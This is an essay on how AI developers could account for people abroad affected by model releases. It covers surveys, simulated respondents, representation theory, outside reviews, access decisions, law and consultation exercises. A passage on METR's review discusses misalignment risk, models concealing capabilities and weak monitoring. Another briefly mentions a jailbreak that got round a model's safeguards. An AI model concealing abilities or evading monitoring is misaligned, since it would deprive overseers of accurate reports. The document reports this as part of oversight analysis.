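GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, faces a problem closer to a frontier developer's. Its staff live mostly in rich countries, and their decisions affect poor people abroad, who have no vote in the organisation. To compare a charity that distributes mosquito nets with one that gives families cash, the staff must decide how much income is worth as much as saving a life. GiveWell used to take the median of its staff's own judgements.

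In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight surveyed more than 1,800 people in poor households in Ghana and Kenya, the people such charities serve. Interviewers asked what they would pay to reduce a risk of death, and had them choose between programmes that save lives and programmes that give cash to families in their community. The respondents put a higher value on saving lives, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell had been using. They also gave more weight to saving young children compared with older people.

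The staff had made their own moral judgements and weren't trying to predict these answers, so the survey doesn't show that they predicted badly. Someone can know that others disagree without changing her mind. The difference still matters, because it could move money from one kind of charity to another. An outsider might easily have guessed the opposite result, reasoning that people who struggle to buy food would care most about income.

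In 2020, GiveWell adopted new values that gave 60% of the weight to a survey of its donors, 10% to its staff, and 30% to the answers from households in Ghana and Kenya. The households, whose lives were at stake, therefore had half as much weight as the donors. If donors and staff agreed on the value of saving a life and the households put it twice as high, the households' answers would raise the combined value by 30% (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3).

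GiveWell had some reason to be cautious about the survey answers. Questions that trade deaths against cash are strange to most people, and different ways of asking can produce very different values. Many respondents preferred saving a life to any amount of cash the interviewers offered, and that preference is hard to turn into a number. A developer that surveyed people about rare disasters would have the same difficulty. It could reasonably combine the answers with other evidence, but it should publish the weight it gives each, as GiveWell did, so that others can see how much the survey affected the result.

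### Language models that answer for absent people

Surveys take time. A developer could instead ask a language model, which has learned from text by all kinds of people, to answer as a nurse in Lagos would, and then as a thousand other imaginary people, all in one morning. Researchers call these simulated respondents, or digital twins when the model has detailed information about a particular person.

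In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) describe several attempts to represent people this way. One team trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could stand in for them in collective decisions. Another project collected people's opinions on a subject and had OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 write statements to represent them. In a trial on abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement chosen for them captured their view excellently or exceptionally.

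That figure is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model can represent people who haven't given their views, because the participants had first told the researchers what they thought. They also judged a finished statement, and agreeing with a statement is easier than writing one. Someone might be satisfied with a statement that leaves out the point on which she differs from everyone else.

Peng and colleagues ran a harder test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They built digital twins of Americans who had answered a long series of questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Detailed personal information helped the models tell people apart but did little to improve their predictions of exact answers. The twins'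 answers also varied less than the real people's, and the twins were more accurate for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. A developer that relied on such twins would therefore get its worst predictions for some of the people it hears from least.

Results for Americans probably overstate how well the method would work for people in rural Nigeria, because models are trained on far less text by people there. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports a 2026 investigation by *The Economist* that compared the values of 25 frontier models with answers from the World Values Survey in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. The models also tended to reduce the variety of moral views.

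This is indirect evidence, because a model whose own answers reflect secular values could still predict a religious person's answers correctly. But errors would be hard to notice, because a model can write a fluent and moving reply in the voice of a Nigerian nurse whether or not any Nigerian nurse would agree with it, and an executive who has never met one has nothing to compare the reply with. Newer models may well predict better than those in the earlier studies, but the developer can find out only by putting the same questions to at least a sample of real people.

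Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a more general objection to proposals to train a language model on a patient's messages and other digital traces so that it can predict which treatment the patient would want. She argues that if those traces contain evidence of the patient's wishes, doctors and relatives can read it directly, with more of its context. Otherwise, the model's answer may sound personal but at best reflects what similar people want.

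The argument that a model is unnecessary is stronger for one patient than for a million affected non-users. A daughter can read her father's letters, but nobody at a developer could read everything nurses in Nigeria have written about their work. A model could find and summarise the relevant parts. The other half of the argument applies fully to developers, because a model can't recover opinions about staged release from people who have never heard of it. Its answer would be a guess about what they might come to think.

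A developer also has an interest in the result. If it asks its own model whether farmers abroad would accept the release of its next model, it chooses the model, writes the question and decides how many times to ask. Landemore similarly points out that when one company's model is used to combine public opinion, everything in the process comes from the same interested party. Models from several companies could check one another, but those companies all profit from releases, and they may share the same blind spots.

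Even if a model predicted everyone's answers perfectly, Lazar and Manuali would still keep it out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, not only for their results, and that people who disagree deeply need fair and open procedures to settle their conflicts. Someone who votes or testifies can change her mind while listening to others, raise a question that nobody asked, and later complain that the decision-makers ignored her. A prediction gives her none of these opportunities, and she may never learn that a company made one.

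If a model accurately predicts what a nurse in Lagos would say about a release, its answers could inform the company and help it count her interests. The prediction doesn't meet her claim to be heard, though, because nobody has listened to her. She has no vote on the release for the prediction to replace, but she could still be worse off if the company used the simulated answers as an excuse not to contact any nurses. A developer would do better to use a simulated nurse to draft and improve its questions, and then put them to real nurses.

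## Advisers, advocates and governments who speak for people outside

AI executives hear about outsiders' needs from charities, campaigners, safety researchers and foreign governments, some of which know those people's lives well. But a nurse in Lagos did not choose the campaigner who mentions her at a meeting in San Francisco, and she may never have heard of him. Before a developer treats what he says as her view, it needs some way to tell whether he has any right to speak for her.

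### Claims to speak for others

The Irish singer Bono once said that he represented many people in Africa "who have no voice at all", and that they had not asked him to. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, think his claim makes some sense even though nobody elected him and most of the people he meant have no idea who he is. Several political theorists have tried to explain when such a claim is legitimate.

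Michael Saward argues in *The Representative Claim* (2010) that representation always involves someone making a claim to an audience, which may accept or reject it. He distinguishes the people a speaker talks about from the speaker's picture of them. Bono, for example, presented Africans to the leaders of rich countries as voiceless, but actual Ghanaians may not have recognised themselves in that picture. For Saward, a claim is democratically legitimate if the people it concerns accept it and are free and informed enough to judge it. Acceptance by the leaders Bono addressed would not make his claim legitimate. This standard is sensible, but few spokespeople on frontier AI could meet it. People who have never heard of a claim can't accept or reject it, so their silence doesn't show a developer whether they would agree.

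Laura Montanaro calls people like Bono self-appointed representatives, because they claim to speak for others who did not choose them. She argues in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012) and her book *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017) that they can be legitimate without elections. They should give a political presence to people whose interests are at stake, and those people should have some way to authorise them and hold them to account. For example, members can leave an organisation or publicly disown it.

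Montanaro also distinguishes the people an organisation speaks for from the people who have power over it. Suppose a charity in London campaigns for Kenyan farmers with money from British donors. Donors who dislike the campaign can stop giving, and the charity will notice within a month, but the farmers may not even know the campaign exists. A developer that meets the charity may therefore hear what appeals to donors rather than what the farmers want.

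Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) puts more emphasis on the audience. She argues that someone becomes an informal political representative when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, whether or not they wanted the role. If colleagues at a developer keep asking an engineer who grew up in Lagos what Nigerians will think of a release, they have made her a spokesperson for more than 200 million people, even if she only gives her own opinion. Salkin thinks informal representatives can be vital to oppressed groups, but that they have duties to the people they represent, such as consulting them and tolerating their criticism. The engineer could start by telling her colleagues that she knows little about rural clinics in Nigeria.

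The authority a spokesperson needs should depend on what they are saying. If they report that criminals are imitating relatives' voices in Yoruba, the developer can check the report, so they don't need to have been elected. If they say that clinics are willing to accept a risk, they are giving up a protection that belongs to other people and need those people's permission. Objections fall in between, because a developer can judge them on their merits, but a campaigner who delays a release may deprive a clinic of a tool it wanted.

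### Representing viewpoints instead of people

Dryzek and Niemeyer say that Bono represents a discourse, meaning a shared way of understanding a subject, including who can act and whose interests count. In Bono's discourse, Africans are victims of nature and an unjust world, can do little for themselves, and have a claim on the conscience of the rich. They add that this view may be uncommon in Africa.

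There are far fewer discourses than people, which makes them easier to represent, so a developer could hear an able advocate for each of the main viewpoints on a release. Dryzek and Niemeyer don't think a viewpoint with more supporters needs more advocates, since one person is enough to point out a flaw in a plan. They also cite research showing that a group that already leans one way tends to become more extreme after discussion. A release meeting in which nearly everyone wants to go ahead would carry that risk. Dryzek and Niemeyer see a use even for views that nobody holds, as when the Catholic Church appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against proposed saints.

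They suggest finding the viewpoints with Q methodology. Researchers collect several hundred statements people have made about a subject and select 35 to 60 of them. Each participant sorts these from the ones she agrees with most to the ones she disagrees with most. Factor analysis, a statistical method, then finds patterns that many of the sortings share, and each pattern indicates a discourse. Each participant also gets a score for how closely her sorting matches each discourse, so the researchers can invite the people who match a discourse best to speak for it.

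A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses this way. The first was a continued commitment to democracy despite its failures, and the person who matched it best was a public relations manager, who scored 70 out of a possible 100. The second was regret at the end of the Soviet Union, matched best by a teacher, who scored 59. The third was support for economic development under a disciplined autocracy. Two people matched it best, with 60 each: a student, and a construction worker who said he did not care about politics. An organiser who chose people by age and occupation would have had no reason to expect those two to agree.

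A similar study of Nigerian health workers might find that some welcome any protection a foreign company offers, while others see it as further dependence on such companies. An executive might never have thought of the second view. But Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that their method could give power to social scientists who are accountable to nobody. They recommend using statements from ordinary speech and letting citizens check the results. A developer that ran the study itself would need those checks even more, because it could leave out the statements it least wanted to hear.

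Dryzek and Niemeyer allow representatives to change their minds, provided they can justify the change in terms that make sense to people who hold the original view. An environmentalist who used to say that nature has value in itself, and now talks only about its economic benefits, may fail this test. A patients' advocate who joins a company's advisory group and then starts talking about the company's competitors may also fail it.

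This theory explains which arguments a developer should hear, but the developer still has to estimate how many people each option would hurt and how badly, from lost savings to deaths in an attack. Two viewpoints may deserve equal time in a meeting even if ten people would suffer under one policy and ten million under the other.

### Power without representation

In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), Jennifer Rubenstein argues that large aid organisations such as Oxfam should be judged on whether they misuse their power. Critics dismiss these organisations by asking who elected them, but she thinks it is a mistake to treat them as failed representatives, because much of their campaigning relies on their own expertise and principles.

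Suppose a developer has room for one African health organisation at a meeting, and a famous international charity takes the place a Nigerian nurses' union would have filled. Even if the charity says nothing false and never claims to speak for nurses, it has used its fame to keep them out. Rubenstein's question is better than Saward's for identifying what is wrong here. It also draws attention to the developer, which has far more power than either organisation because it decides whom to invite and can ignore whoever attends.

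But when a developer wants to rely on someone's agreement, it still matters who that person or group represents. A charity can't accept a risk on the nurses' behalf, however well it uses its power.

### What an outside reviewer can check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has looked more closely at Anthropic's safety claims than almost any other outsider. It has reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which sets out the company's case in numbered claims. On misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic claims that its models probably can't hide strong abilities and that it has considered a wide enough range of threats.

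The report rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in the previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on its implications for computer security. The post adds that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed for eleven months. If insiders can miss a gap for that long, outside checks are useful to non-users.

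Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

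This is only partly reassuring, because an assurance based on what a model can't do no longer applies once there is a more capable model. The evidence was also limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

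Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, since some information would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets a METR team see roughly what employees see and publish conclusions. METR used this access to produce two further assessments in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.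 METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check those conclusions.

Some critics think the arrangement is worthless. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and has close social ties to the industry. METR acknowledges the ties and shares a building with some AI company employees. The October review was rather critical, which suggests that these ties have not silenced METR. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

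Even a perfectly independent METR would not speak for the people at risk. Suppose it established that a release had a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An executive who would accept 1 in 100 and a farmer who would accept only 1 in 10,000 could both believe the figure and still disagree about the release. METR could not determine from its expertise or access whose limit should apply. It also reviewed the dangers in Anthropic's report, and a farmer may care more about one the report leaves out, such as fraud in his own language.

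METR doesn't claim to represent the public, but Salkin's account shows how it could end up in that role. If journalists or ministers hear that METR agrees the risk is low, they may assume that someone has looked after everyone's interests. Reviewers can make this mistake less likely by listing what they did not examine, as Jurkovic and colleagues did with their sources.

Campaigners can raise matters that a reviewer's contract leaves out. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a long answer by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company for loosening its safety policy and for a draft law that would make it very hard for the US government to block a model. Amodei agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, defended others, and wrote that a company of Anthropic's size ought to face harsh criticism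 almost daily. Calvin had no electoral mandate entitling him to an answer, and got one because his argument was good and public and because Amodei chose to reply. A less prominent critic in Lagos could not count on getting a reply.

### Who got access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release to protect people outside the company. The company judged the model too dangerous to release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the plan to let selected defenders use it first, so that they would have a head start on attackers.

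All the launch partners were based in the United States. Most were technology or security companies (Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Amazon Web Services and Palo Alto Networks). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software security.

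On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the roughly 50 original partners, who had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access.

Anthropic had good reasons not to widen access at once. It said it had no safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing such a model, and knew of no other developer that did. Wider access would not have sped up repairs much either, because the partners were already finding flaws faster than people could check and fix them. The company also expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so defenders had to use the time well. A hospital patient who understood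 all this would probably have preferred the restricted release to a general one.

The choice of partners is more open to criticism. Anthropic picked organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This protects anyone who depends on widely used software, including many hospital patients in Lagos, but a clinic whose software serves 40,000 patients would fall far short of that number. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to such tools, so the roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them.

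Anthropic decided who counted as a defender, and a clinic or government that disagreed had nobody else to ask. A company that controls a tool this important makes decisions that people usually expect governments to make. For example, it may have to decide whether a foreign security agency wants the model to protect hospitals or to spy on journalists.

### The US order and Europe's wait

Despite its wealth and power, the European Union waited months for access. *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the French technology site BDM, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could test Anthropic's newer model in September only after five months of negotiations. *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), from Nieuws.nl, reports that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier.

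Soon after that promise, on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Fable 5 was on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

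The government cited national security. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The company said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It thought that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every new release. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent and fair procedure.

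Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and US officials said the jailbreak could enable attacks. If the officials were right, speed mattered, and the people they protected could have been anywhere in the world. But nationality was a poor way to sort attackers from defenders. As written, the order barred a French hospital's security team and would have let an American criminal keep his account. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and warned that AI companies might need to check their users' nationality.

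The order's effects were uneven. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. For a time, these companies had a tool for finding flaws that ENISA, the agency responsible for helping to protect 450 million Europeans, did not have.

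The government had lifted the restrictions by the start of July. Domino and Weedon note that Anthropic afterwards published a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a programme for reporting them. ENISA got access only in September, so the order probably explains just part of its wait. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) both reported on the access. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not use, according to Nieuws.nl. BDM reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

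### What the law requires before a release

The EU's AI Act has included rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign an accompanying code of practice, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, agree to send the Commission a safety report by the time the model goes on sale. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, but the Commission can later demand changes or have the model withdrawn from the European market.

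The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. But it defines systemic risk by effects on the European market and requires developers to assess risks "at Union level", so a wave of fraud that hit only Nigerian farmers would not obviously count as a systemic risk. Nigerians may still benefit, because a developer that adds a safeguard for Europe will often keep it everywhere.

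California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and with each new frontier model they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. As in OpenAI's document for regulators, a risk counts as catastrophic above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The victims don't have to be in California, so the law as written covers foreigners more fully than the European one does. But only California's attorney general, whom people abroad don't elect, can sue a developer for breaking these rules.

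Neither law requires a developer to consult people in other countries before a release. At the federal level, Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Export controls can stop a release to foreigners, as they did in June, but their purpose is to protect American security, and they give foreigners no influence over the US government.

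### Governments that cannot or will not speak

A government can represent its people in a release decision only if it can find out what a model does and persuade the developer to listen. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test its safeguards. Few other governments could have done so. When ten governments and blocs launched an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, Kenya was the only African member. A country without its own institute has to rely on what the developer and foreign testers choose to tell it.

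Governments need leverage as well as technical skill. The EU can fine a developer or close off a market of 450 million people, yet its negotiations still took five months. A country with few paying customers has much less to threaten a developer with. Its government could negotiate as part of a regional group or hire experts jointly with other governments. That would help with the clinic's software, which neighbouring countries may also use, but members might disagree about which hospitals to protect first.

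Some governments don't speak for the people a release would endanger. A ruler who jails journalists may want a hacking model to read their messages. If a developer assumed he spoke for his people, it would be helping someone they need protection from. Even a democratic government may neglect a minority that speaks a different language, or accept risks to its farmers' safety to get a data centre. A developer should therefore listen to governments about public services and national law, and look for other sources on groups that those governments persecute or ignore.

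Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss the political theorist Dennis Thompson's proposal for a "tribune for non-citizens", an official who would speak inside one country's government for people its policies affect abroad. They expect such tribunes to be least welcome where people need them most, so Sweden might accept one but a superpower probably would not. A company, however, could appoint one without waiting for its government.

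### What Global South groups asked for at the UN

The United Nations gives every government a seat, including those with no leverage over AI developers. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025, met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies and civil society groups can exchange views there, but the Dialogue can't order a developer to delay releasing a model.

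*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, from the Forum and the Global South Alliance, set out what these two networks of campaigners from poorer countries wanted from the meeting. They argued that American and Chinese corporations control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while people in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water but have no power over the results. They called for an end to this "extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer data rules, and investment in public computing power for the whole world. They also asked for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law that all countries share a duty but those that did more of the damage, and have more money, must do more about it.

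None of the five demands concerns a particular model's release date or safeguards. Goodin's point about the agenda applies here, because a developer that asked these groups only about a release date would miss what they care about most: who owns the industry and who pays for it. They might still have views on a release that could shut down hospitals, but they would probably object to discussing it as if those questions were settled.

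The two networks are self-appointed too, and a nurse in Lagos may care more about working equipment than about public computing power. They probably have a better claim to speak for people in the South than Bono did, since campaigners there can join or criticise them more easily. On Dryzek and Niemeyer's account, they can be useful without everyone's agreement because they bring a viewpoint that developers rarely hear from customers. Dryzek and Niemeyer credit similar groups with making the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund justify themselves in more than economic terms. Both institutions answer to governments, though, and a private developer has less reason to respond.

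### Consulting the people next door

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty whose members are mostly European, lets people comment on projects in another country that are likely to cause serious environmental harm across the border, such as nuclear power stations, oil refineries and large dams. The country planning the project must notify the country it could affect, no later than it informs its own public. If the neighbour wants to take part, it receives the environmental assessment, and people in the area at risk must have an opportunity to comment equivalent to the one given to the planning country's own public. The two governments then consult each other. The country planning the project still makes the decision, but it must take the comments into account and send its neighbour the decision and the reasons for it.

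The treaty also applies to unlikely disasters. In 2016 its compliance committee found that the United Kingdom had broken the rules by approving a nuclear power station at Hinkley Point without notifying other countries. The British government thought serious harm abroad was too unlikely to require notification. The committee answered that nobody could rule out such harm in a major accident. A developer that calls a catastrophic risk low is in much the same position as the British government, and under the Espoo approach its neighbours would be entitled to see and dispute its assessment.

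The Espoo Convention currently does little about frontier AI, because it covers physical projects and the United States signed but never ratified it. At most, it might apply to a large gas-fired power station built for a data centre near a border between two member countries.

The procedure would also be harder to use for a model than for a dam. The people downstream of a dam are easy to find, whereas a hacking model could affect almost every country. Notifying all of them might reveal flaws to attackers, and a six-month consultation could use up all of the head start that Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders. A longer wait is easier to justify before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can take them back. The equivalent-opportunity rule would be much easier to adopt. If a developer invites comments on a release from people in California, it can accept them from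 people in Nigeria on the same terms.

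## Asking affected people directly

An open invitation to comment on a release would mostly attract people who already follow AI news. A nurse in Lagos, for example, would probably never see it. If a developer wants to know what she thinks, someone has to ask her directly. What they learn will depend on how they ask and who chose the questions.

### Four ways of asking

A survey asks many people the same questions, so it is the best way to find out how common an opinion is. But respondents can only answer the questions they are asked, so a survey about how polite chatbots are will not uncover phone fraud conducted in Yoruba. People also answer questions about subjects they have never thought about, and those answers may mean little.

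Interviewers can ask follow-up questions. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, many people first said they wanted help with work. When the interviewer asked what that would do for them, some said they wanted more time with their families. A survey might have recorded only the first answer. However, interviews don't reliably show how common a view is unless the interviewer selects a representative sample of the population.

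A mini-public is a small group chosen by lottery to resemble a population, like the jury that considered the Queensland road. It can show what ordinary people think once they have studied and discussed the trade-offs. This is useful for frontier AI because most people affected by a release have no settled opinion about it. But the organisers choose the witnesses and the briefing papers, so they can steer the result without meaning to.

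A developer can also consult a specific community, such as the managers of rural clinics. This is the most likely way to learn facts that outsiders don't know. But the people who turn up may not represent the rest, and a community that distrusts the organisers may stay away, as two groups did in Queensland.

All four methods could help with the clinics. A survey would show how many run software that nobody maintains, and interviews would show what happens on a ward when the computers fail. A mini-public could consider whether protecting the clinics is worth a delay for everyone else. The clinics' managers could explain what help they could use in six weeks.

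### What developers have asked

Anthropic used public opinion to train a model in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical and off-topic proposals, which left 275.

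To decide which statements had enough support, the team then used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they voted, and multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just short of the 0.723 a statement needed. This stopped a majority from overriding a large minority. It protected a very small group with unusual interests much less, because the software would count its members within one of the two large groups.

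The researchers turned the winning statements into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a test model on it. About half the ideas in this public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The test model did as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less bias in all nine categories tested.

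According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic also used one clause in training a model it released. But the public did not get a regular role. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts.

Anthropic ran its largest exercise over one week in December 2025. It invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. They talked about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Anthropic said the answers would inform how it builds Claude, and it planned a further study of users' wellbeing, but it did not announce any specific change to a model.

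Meta has held several Community Forums. Participants answer a survey, read briefing papers, discuss proposals in small groups and question experts, then answer the survey again. Landemore reports that nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality at the 2022 forum. In 2023, according to Sulots, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. At a 2024 forum, participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

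Two more forums followed in November 2025. In one, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). In the other, the *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, Meta worked with companies including Microsoft and PayPal to consult 503 people in India and the United States. Participants accepted agents for routine tasks, but wanted safeguards such as final approval before an agent did anything risky. A speaker quoted by Democracy Technologies called Meta's commitment to using this kind of input "very real". Neither account of the 2025 forums names a product or policy that changed as a result.

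In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to influence AI, and required each experiment to include at least 500 people. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly interviewed some of the teams. Most had enjoyed the project and said OpenAI did not interfere, but many had the impression that the company wasn't very interested in the results. The results did not bind OpenAI, which preferred principles about how a chatbot should behave to accounts of people's problems.

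Also in 2023, OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to a public ranking of AI's risks, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The thousand Americans who took part wanted regulation and careful monitoring after release. They could add their own concerns to the list, and Citizens Foundation reports that participants wrote all of the top five. A list written only by experts might have missed what people cared about most.

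In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts, such as political ones. OpenAI used a model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, and found that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. It used the disagreements to propose changes to the rules. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

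### Non-users and release decisions

Anthropic's interviews excluded people without an account. Its 2023 exercise screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such people had given poor data in a trial run. This screening would have kept out some of the people least likely to have a voice elsewhere. OpenAI's participants in 2025 varied in how much they used AI, but all had to be able to read English.

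Meta's forums seem to have reached non-users. In the forum on glasses, 58% of participants spent no time using AI for work or school, though some may have used it at home. Participants noticed that glasses that record their surroundings also affect people who don't wear them. Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73% during the forum, partly out of concern for other people's privacy. But the organisers had worded that proposal from the wearer's point of view. Five other proposals covered who should decide how people use the glasses in public, and none named bystanders.

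In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed the general public for the first time, collecting answers from 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over (Anthropic, 2026). Among people who did not use AI, 70% worried that it would cause job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it every day at work. Part of this gap may come from the kinds of people who adopt AI early, but a developer that asked only its regular users would still underestimate how worried everyone else is.

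On some questions, users are a reasonable guide to the public. People who used AI daily both at work and at home supported government involvement at about the same rate as everyone else, 74% compared with 71%. But they were much less likely to say that companies should slow or stop AI development. Heavy users are therefore a poor substitute for the public on that question, which is probably the closest of these to a release decision.

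Americans' views are also a poor guide to what people elsewhere think. After the 2024 forum, 89% of the Nigerian participants thought generative AI had a positive effect on their lives, compared with 47% of the Americans in the 2025 forum. The forums covered different subjects in different years, so the exact gap means little, but Nigerians are probably less wary of AI than Americans are.

None of these exercises asked participants whether, when, or to whom a developer should release a particular model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists "how and when to release models" among the choices that a small share of those affected make for everyone else. But the exercises the organization ran with Anthropic and OpenAI were about a chatbot's behavior and AI's risks in general.

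OpenAI's leader says he wants more than this. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society needs to ensure that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes", and not only by AI laboratories. He may have had elected governments in mind, and OpenAI does accept some regulation. But a release is a key decision about AI, and under OpenAI's own framework, Altman or someone he appoints makes it.

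### Twenty people in a thousand

Suppose a developer asks a random sample of 1,000 people about a release that would harm a group making up 2% of the population. The sample will include about 20 people from that group.

With 95% confidence, the margin of error for a percentage is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share who give an answer and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, so that p is 0.5. For all 1,000 people it is then about 3 percentage points, but for the group of 20 it is about 22. If 11 of the 20 object to the release, the true share of objectors in the group could be anywhere from about 33% to 77%. The developer would know what the public thinks quite precisely and still not know whether most of the people it might hurt are against the release.

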